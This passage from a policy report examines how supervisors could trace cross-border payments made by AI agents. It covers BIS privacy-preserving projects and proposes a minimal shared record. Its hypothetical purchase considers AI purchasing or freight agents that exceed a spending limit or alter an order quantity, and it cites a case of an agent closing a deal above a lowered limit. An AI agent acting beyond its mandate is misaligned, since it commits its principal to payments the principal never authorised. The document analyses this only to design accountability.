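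Zero-knowledge proofs extend this idea to more complicated claims, such as the claim that a customer isn't on a sanctions list. But a proof doesn't show that the hidden record is true, so a bank that entered the wrong customer's name could produce a valid proof about the wrong person.

### Aurora and the value of pooling

For BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023), researchers simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, who used 29 financial institutions. They planted schemes in which launderers split up dirty money, pass it through layers of accounts and recombine it. Then they compared ways of finding the launderers.

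| Arrangement | What crosses borders | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each institution alone, using fixed rules | Nothing | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Each institution alone, using machine learning | Nothing | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| National pools | Nothing | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| National pools and a shared model | Model updates | 70% | Over 75% |
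| A shared model, with data kept at each institution | Model updates | Slightly under 70% | 40% |
| One international pool | Protected payment records | About 75% | 80% |

With an international pool of unprotected data, the best model found about 80% of the launderers, so privacy protection cost roughly five percentage points.

The BIS says that the shared arrangements found up to three times as many launderers as fixed rules at isolated institutions. Part of that gain came from better software, since machine learning more than doubled the detection rate without any sharing. Training a shared model while every institution kept its own data helped find more launderers, but it cut false alarms by no more than machine learning did at isolated institutions. It was also worse than the international pool at exposing whole networks.

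The researchers first tried to encrypt all the pooled data homomorphically, but the encrypted files were too large to handle, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. They then encrypted only the personal details, such as account identifiers, and added random noise to the payment data.

The artificial data made the task easier than it would be in practice. Every institution used the same fields and left none blank, and no scheme lasted more than 14 days. The models also learned from examples in which the researchers had correctly labelled every launderer, whereas real banks never discover most of theirs. BIS's *Project Aurora* web page describes plans for real-world trials in a second phase, and in July 2025 BIS invited organisations to submit case studies.

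### Hertha and what a payment system can see

A payment system has data on transfers among all its member banks but little information about their customers. *Project Hertha* (2025), by the BIS and the Bank of England, tested whether the system's transfer data could help the banks. The payment system analysed the time, amount and purpose of each payment centrally, with codes in place of account holders' names. The project didn't use any of the four methods above.

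The data, modelled on the UK, represented 1.8 million accounts and 308 million payments over a year. Working alone, the banks found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system found 39%. When the banks used the payment system's risk scores in their own models, they found 49%, or about 12% more accounts than they had found alone. For types of scheme absent from the models' training data, the share rose from 33% to 41%.

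Each of these tests flagged 1% of accounts, the same share that were illicit, so about half of the flagged accounts were innocent even when the banks and the payment system worked together. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, the innocent share fell to 5%, but it missed most of the illicit accounts.

Supervisors of AI agents may find it hard to match these results. The payment system's models found 39% of illicit accounts after training on confirmed cases, but only 6% when they looked for unusual behaviour, and there are few confirmed cases of wrongdoing by agents to train on. The simulation also covered only one country and left out business accounts, so its results are of little use for understanding payments between a Dutch manufacturer and a Singapore supplier.

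### Mandala and checks before payment

With Mandala, the BIS wanted to prevent improper payments instead of finding them afterwards. BIS's *Project Mandala* (2024) describes two test cases, a loan from a Singapore company to a Malaysian one and a South Korean company's purchase of an Australian company's debt. The system combines several of the methods:

1. The sending bank enters the countries, type of transaction and amount. Software lists the rules that apply, including rules from the receiving bank.
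2. The sending bank checks its customer against a public sanctions list and creates a zero-knowledge proof. The proof includes a hash of the list, so the receiving bank can confirm which version the sender used.
3. The two banks use private matching to check the customer against the receiving bank's own blacklist.
4. For the Malaysian loan, a joint computation with the central bank shows whether the loan would exceed a limit on borrowing from abroad.
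5. The sending bank gives the proofs a single compliance check ID and puts that ID in the Swift payment message.

The ID links the payment to the evidence of the checks. It fits in an existing field for instructions to the receiving bank, so banks could use the same approach to point to a check of an AI agent's mandate. They would first have to agree on what the check covered.

The BIS ran the Swift test with two test banks in an experimental environment. The test showed that the components work together but produced no figures on how many improper payments the system would stop. The BIS also says that a valid proof is enough for an auditor to verify compliance, which seems too generous because the bank may have entered the wrong customer. A better safeguard would be for regulators to spot-check the data behind the proofs, as the BIS also suggests. According to the BIS's *Project Mandala*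 web page, a second phase with seven central banks began in November 2025 and will measure the benefits.

### Closer to real use

Swift (2025) and 13 financial institutions trained a shared model on ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Swift planned to use real transactions in the next phase.

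Financial intelligence units, the public offices that receive reports of suspicious payments, already match data across borders. Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025) reports that an improved version of FIU.net, which helps EU units and Europol match their data, started on 3 February 2025. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority will host it, according to Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026). Outside the EU, the Egmont Group, a worldwide association of these units, is still developing a matching system, according to its *Annual Report 2024 2025* (2026).

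GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that participants at an October summit still complained that units receive reports they can't match across borders. Participants also said that financial institutions often hold back information the law allows them to share. Clearer legal guidance might help those institutions more than new cryptography.

### Leaks, costs and evidence

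*Earn While You Reveal* (Abadi, 2023) points out that private matching always reveals some information when it finds a match. A dishonest regulator could exploit this by putting all 2.5 million LEIs on its own list, which would reveal every LEI on the other regulator's list. Repeated questions about totals can also reveal a single firm's spending. If a regulator learns that 50 firms' agents spent $9.2 million and that the same group without one firm spent $8.7 million, it can work out that the missing firm's agents spent $500,000.

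Random noise can blur the totals. But if the system adds new noise each time, someone can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the typical error to a tenth. A better system would repeat its first answer and limit the number of related questions. For matching, regulators could cap the length of each list and require a case reference for every entry. An independent overseer could check the references, as one does for US searches of Swift data.

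Computing time and cost are smaller obstacles for supervisors than for payment companies. In Mandala's benchmarks, generating a proof for a standard hashing task took between 18 and 213 seconds and cost between 0.6 and 5 cents, depending on the hardware. That is too slow for an agent buying data for 30 cents, but an investigator can wait. The French banking supervisor, ACPR, reported in its *Tech Sprint 2022 summary report* (2023) that even the methods it had expected to be most demanding could handle its test problem. Aurora's failed attempt at full encryption suggests that very large datasets are still difficult.

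The legal status of the results is less certain. Encrypted names may still be personal data because someone with the key can recover them. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct data from model updates. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling helps EU authorities that share codes without the key, but it doesn't settle how other countries' bank secrecy laws treat encrypted customer details. Mandala also leaves open who would be liable if one bank relied on another's faulty check.

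A model's risk score would be weak evidence in court because the accused could ask which payments produced it, which is hard to determine with Hertha's more complex models. The usual reply is that a score or a match only has to give a regulator grounds to request particular records, which the regulator can then test and show to a court.

### Which of the five questions can these methods answer?

| Question | What the methods can show | When an investigator needs the original |
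|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Two logs contain the same agent instance identifier | To look for signs that a thief used the agent's key |
| On whose authority? | A signed mandate allowed the amount | To see who set the limit, and whether a manager changed it in a separate message |
| What happened, in what order? | One log's timestamp is earlier than another's | To learn what the agents agreed and check how accurate the clocks were |
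| Who holds the record? | Another organisation has a record with the same linking key | Not for this question |
| Who may lawfully read it? | Nothing | To judge which parts the law protects |

The methods are most useful for finding out who holds a record, which a regulator needs to know before making a request under the IOSCO memoranda. If private matching shows that a broker in Singapore has an order with the same identifier as a suspicious order in Amsterdam, the Dutch regulator can name the broker and the order and ask for the log to be preserved quickly.

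These methods are less useful when a dispute depends on what the agents told each other. In the hypothetical purchase, a private comparison could show that the manufacturer's log lists 333 parts and the supplier's lists 400. An investigator would have to read the messages to find out which agent changed the number.

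## One cross-border transaction traced through the records

A Dutch supervisor could prove today that the manufacturer in the hypothetical purchase paid $48,000, and probably that its agent's mandate allowed only $40,000. The supervisor might never learn why the two amounts differ. The banks' records share a reference, but the records of what the agents agreed have few identifiers in common, and some of the companies that hold them don't have to answer a Dutch authority.

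Suppose De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) is examining how the Dutch bank handles payments ordered by AI agents, and picks this purchase of machine parts, made six months ago, to test. The purchase itself would give DNB little reason to investigate, but DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026) warns that the payment chain is becoming more complex and less transparent, which makes transactions hard to monitor.

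### The trace with today's records

DNB starts with the Dutch bank's payment file. The file contains the UETR, which leads to the other banks, and the purchase order number, PO-2291, which leads to the manufacturer.

| Holder and record | Key to the next record | DNB's legal route | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch bank: payment order and message | UETR; PO-2291 | Direct demand to a bank it supervises | No agreed field for the agent or its mandate |
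| New York bank: account entries, sanctions check | UETR | Request to US bank supervisors | None, if they help |
| Singapore bank: credit to the supplier | Invoice number, if the payment included it | Request to the Monetary Authority of Singapore | None, if it helps |
| Manufacturer: mandate, agent's log, order | PO-2291; freight booking number; session code at the model host | Demand for information DNB needs to examine the bank | Log doesn't identify the running copy; mandate omits any message from the manager |
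| US model host: text sent to the model | Session code, if the manufacturer saved it | Manufacturer retrieves its own data | Host may have deleted the text |
| Singapore supplier: sales agent's log, invoice | PO-2291 | No direct route; voluntary help | Negotiation took place before PO-2291 existed |
| Indian freight firm: freight agent's log, booking | Booking number | No direct route; voluntary help | Firm deleted the log after 90 days |

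The payment records are easy to match. DNB can give its foreign counterparts the UETR, and their replies should confirm that the $48,000 reached the supplier.

The manufacturer isn't a bank, but Dutch administrative law lets a supervisor demand from anyone the information it reasonably needs for its task. DNB can therefore get the mandate, the order for 400 parts and the purchasing agent's log.

PO-2291 is little help in tracing the negotiation because the manufacturer created the number only after the agents had agreed. The earlier messages, in which the quantity may have changed from 333 parts to 400, don't contain it. If the supplier cooperated, DNB would still have to match the two companies' messages by time and wording. Derivatives supervisors have faced the same problem. The FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) warns that matching reports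 without a shared transaction identifier is complex and likely to be inaccurate.

The freight agent's log is gone, but DNB can still look at the manufacturer's copy of the booking. Dutch customs should also have an import declaration, although tax secrecy may restrict its use. Both documents would show that 400 parts were shipped, but not who first asked for 400.

### The same trace with the proposed records

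GLEIF's proposed mandate credential would have let the Dutch bank refuse the payment. Suppose the bank saved the credential but didn't check the limit, so the payment went through, leaving a transaction to reconstruct.

DNB could then trace the payment from the bank's file to the officer who authorised the agent. If every copy of the agent had its own key, the signature would also identify the copy that ordered the payment. The manufacturer's log would include a record of any change of authority, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, and a receipt from an outside registration service would show when the manufacturer registered that record.

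A shared trace ID would connect the three companies' logs from the start of the negotiation, but it would not prove which request the freight agent had received. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) argues that a verifiable trail needs a cryptographic link from each task to the one before it, as well as signatures. If the freight agent's record contained the hash of the purchasing agent's request, DNB could check whether that request specified 333 or 400.

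The remaining breaks in the trail are mostly legal. DNB still couldn't order the Indian freight firm to produce a record, even if it could name the one it wanted. A hash in the manufacturer's log could confirm that text from the model host was genuine, but it couldn't recover text the host had deleted. And if the manager had raised the limit by phone, there might be no record of the change.

### Who caused the $8,000 excess?

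DNB can use the accepted order, the payment and the mandate in force at the time to prove that the purchase exceeded the limit. The order came to $48,000 (400 × $120), the bank paid that sum, and the mandate allowed $40,000. Today the mandate is the weakest of these records, because the manufacturer could have rewritten it undetected unless the supplier saved its hash.

To find the cause, DNB looks for the earliest record that mentions 400 parts and for any record that changes the $40,000 limit, because an order for 333 parts would have cost $39,960 and stayed within it.

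| Possible cause | What DNB would find | Record it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent ignored its limit | The text sent to the model included the $40,000 limit, and the agent was the first to propose 400 parts | Model host's text |
| Manager raised the limit | A message allowed $50,000 before the agent placed the order | Manager's message, with a reliable time |
| Freight agent changed the quantity | It received a request for 333 parts but told the supplier to send 400 to fill a pallet | Freight agent's log |
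| Sales agent changed the quantity | Both agents agreed on 333, but the supplier's confirmation said 400 | Both sides' messages |
| Thief used the purchasing agent's key | The signature is valid, but none of the agent's sessions contains the order | Complete list of sessions |

Evidence that the freight agent introduced the 400 wouldn't clear the purchasing agent, which still ordered a payment of $48,000. Its software should have compared that sum with the limit. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would record separately which agent chose an action, which one carried it out, and which limits the software checked. DNB could use those details to tell a bad request from a missing check.

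If the manager raised the limit before the purchase, the agent may have done exactly what it was told. If the manager's role credential covered purchases of up to $100,000, the manager had the power to raise the limit and would be at fault only for failing to update the mandate. Otherwise, the manager would have caused the excess. A message sent after the purchase might approve the deal, but it couldn't have been the agent's reason for making it.

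The limit could also have fallen during the negotiation. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who lowers an agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while it is negotiating. The agent checks its authority only at the beginning, so it closes the deal above the new limit. If the Dutch manufacturer had cut its limit from $50,000 to $40,000 in the same way, the fault would lie in how its software checked permissions. DNB would need to know when the limit changed and when the agent last read it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) likewise says an independent reviewer must be able to determine whether each access was authorised when it occurred.

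The supplier's signed log may contradict the manufacturer's. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) proposes keeping both accounts, each under the name of the company that issued it, instead of merging them. DNB could then look for evidence that neither company controls, such as a hash saved by a third party.

Finding the cause also doesn't determine who pays. In many legal systems, the manufacturer would still owe the full $48,000 if it had given the supplier good reason to believe that the agent was authorized to place the order.

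### How completeness falls along the chain

To settle the cause, DNB would want records from the manufacturer, the model host, the supplier, the freight firm and the Dutch bank. If each independently has a 0.95 probability of keeping and supplying a matching record, the probability that DNB gets all five is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Raising each party's probability to 0.99 raises the probability of getting all five to 0.95. Adding the two foreign banks lowers these results to 0.70 and 0.93.

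The 0.95 and 0.99 are assumptions, since nobody has measured these rates for agents' logs. European derivatives reports suggest that even 0.95 may be optimistic. In ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), the share of records flagged as unpaired fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to between 10% and 12% at the end of 2025. If each of the five holders failed that often, the chain would survive only 53% to 59% of the time. The comparison is rough, because pairing two reports is a different task from keeping a log. But the law requires firms to report derivatives in a standard format, and most agents' logs are not subject to any such requirement.

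Failures may not be independent. Suppose all five companies use one log provider, and its faults cause every loss. With the same 5% failure rate, the whole chain survives with probability 0.95 instead of 0.77, because the losses fall in the same cases. But DNB loses all five records in one case in 20, compared with about one in three million if the failures are independent. If instead the companies kept their own separate failures and a shared fault also struck 2% of cases, the probability of a complete chain would fall from 0.77 to 0.76.

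A more serious problem is that a company may be less likely to supply a record that shows it was at fault. If the manufacturer supplied its record only half the time in such cases, and the others still supplied theirs 95% of the time, DNB would get the whole chain only 41% of the time. If an independent holder also kept a copy of each record and failed to supply it 5% of the time, DNB would get a complete set about 97% of the time, even if the manufacturer still supplied its own record only half the time.

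### Three ways to hold the records

Governments could collect records of agents' transactions in one international repository, or in national repositories joined by common keys. They could also leave the records with the parties and request them when needed. The entries below are judgements based on the earlier cases.

| | One international repository | National repositories with common keys | Records left with the parties |
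|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Minutes, once the reports are in | Days, if countries answer automatically | Months |
| **Cost** | High, for one very large system | Probably highest in total, because each country builds a system | Low until an inquiry, then high for each case |
| **Breach exposure** | Every country's transactions | One country's transactions | One company's transactions |
| **Discovery of unknown patterns** | Best | Good, if countries run joint searches | Poor |
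| **Legal feasibility** | Lowest; needs a treaty and changes to secrecy laws | Moderate; needs national laws and agreements to share | Highest, but with no direct route to the supplier or freight firm |

With an international repository, DNB could find the order, the booking and the payment in one search, but getting the data into the repository would be much harder. The FSB study found in 2014 that India, Brazil, Russia and Turkey let their derivatives repositories send data only to national authorities. A similar restriction might keep an Indian freight firm's reports out of an international repository.

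With national repositories, DNB could send the transaction's key to Singapore, India and the United States and receive the matching records. Pattern detection might also work nearly as well as with a single repository, as it did for national pools with a shared model in Project Aurora's simulation.

People would still need to chase errors in the repositories. In the exercise ESMA describes, national authorities contacted 86 firms about 228 problems with derivatives reports. A year later, 65% of the problems had improved significantly. When the two sides of a cross-border trade disagreed, ESMA could not assign responsibility to one country in advance, so authorities in both might have to follow up.

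Leaving records with the parties protects most purchases, which nobody will ever investigate. But DNB would need to know whom to ask, and the log might be gone before the request arrived. For derivatives, the FSB (2014) compared a central database, a central index to data held elsewhere, and separate collection by each authority. It found the first two "highly preferable" to the third, which was the only method then available.

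That verdict applies only partly here, because derivatives were already in repositories and their risks could spread through the financial system. A government would find it much harder to justify collecting records of everyone's purchases of coats and machine parts. The best compromise may be national repositories that hold only a short record of each larger cross-border purchase, while the companies keep the full messages. A value threshold would reduce the intrusion, though a dishonest buyer could split one large order into several small ones.

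### The smallest shared record

The nine fields below are an inference from the cases, not an existing standard. Each company would create a record when an agent accepted an order, passed on a task or ordered a payment, and when someone set or changed a limit.

| Field | Example | What DNB could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction code | 32 random characters, created before the negotiation | Which messages, booking and payment belong together |
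| Hash of the preceding record | Hash of the request that led to this event | Whether the freight agent received 333 or 400 |
| Company and counterparty | Two LEIs or company registration numbers | Who holds the matching record |
| Agent instance identifier | buyer-17, copy 31 | Which of fifty copies acted |
| Mandate and limit check | Mandate's hash; "limit exceeded" | Which limit applied and whether software checked it |
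| Event and terms | Accept order; 400 parts; $48,000 | What each side agreed |
| Time and clock error | 10:00:02.1 UTC, within 0.1 seconds | Whether the limit changed before the purchase |
| Location and deletion date | Manufacturer's archive, until 31 December 2033 | Where the full messages are and how long they will last |
| Signature | Company's signature on all the other fields | Who vouches for the record |

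Existing proposals contain many of these fields. The sample log in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has 12 fields, including the identities of both agents, the permissions used and the outcome, but none for a price or quantity. The shared record can leave out the model version and the model's reasoning, because an investigator can get them from the full log.

The transaction code should be random so that it reveals nothing about the company. The identifier for derivatives begins with a company's LEI, so a repository that wants to hide the company's name has to remove the identifier too. The FSB study points out that nobody can then find duplicate reports. Without hyphens, the random code fits in the 35-character end-to-end identification field of a bank payment, and the manufacturer could move PO-2291 to the remittance information.

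The manufacturer should also add a long random number to the mandate before hashing it, so that a supplier can't work out the limit by guessing.

Companies should exchange these records and keep the copies they receive. Before either agent committed its principal, both would confirm the terms in a fixed format, as Reid and colleagues recommend. A confirmation for 333 parts followed by an order for 400 would then be easy to notice. The exchange would also provide second copies, making a complete chain more likely. It would ease part of the legal problem too, because DNB could get the supplier's signed terms from the manufacturer in the Netherlands, without a request to Singapore.

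This wouldn't cover every exchange. If the freight agent told the supplier to send 400 parts, the manufacturer would have no copy of that message. The supplier's record would contain the message's hash, so DNB could see that the order followed from a message the manufacturer had never sent. DNB would still need help from Singapore or India to read it.
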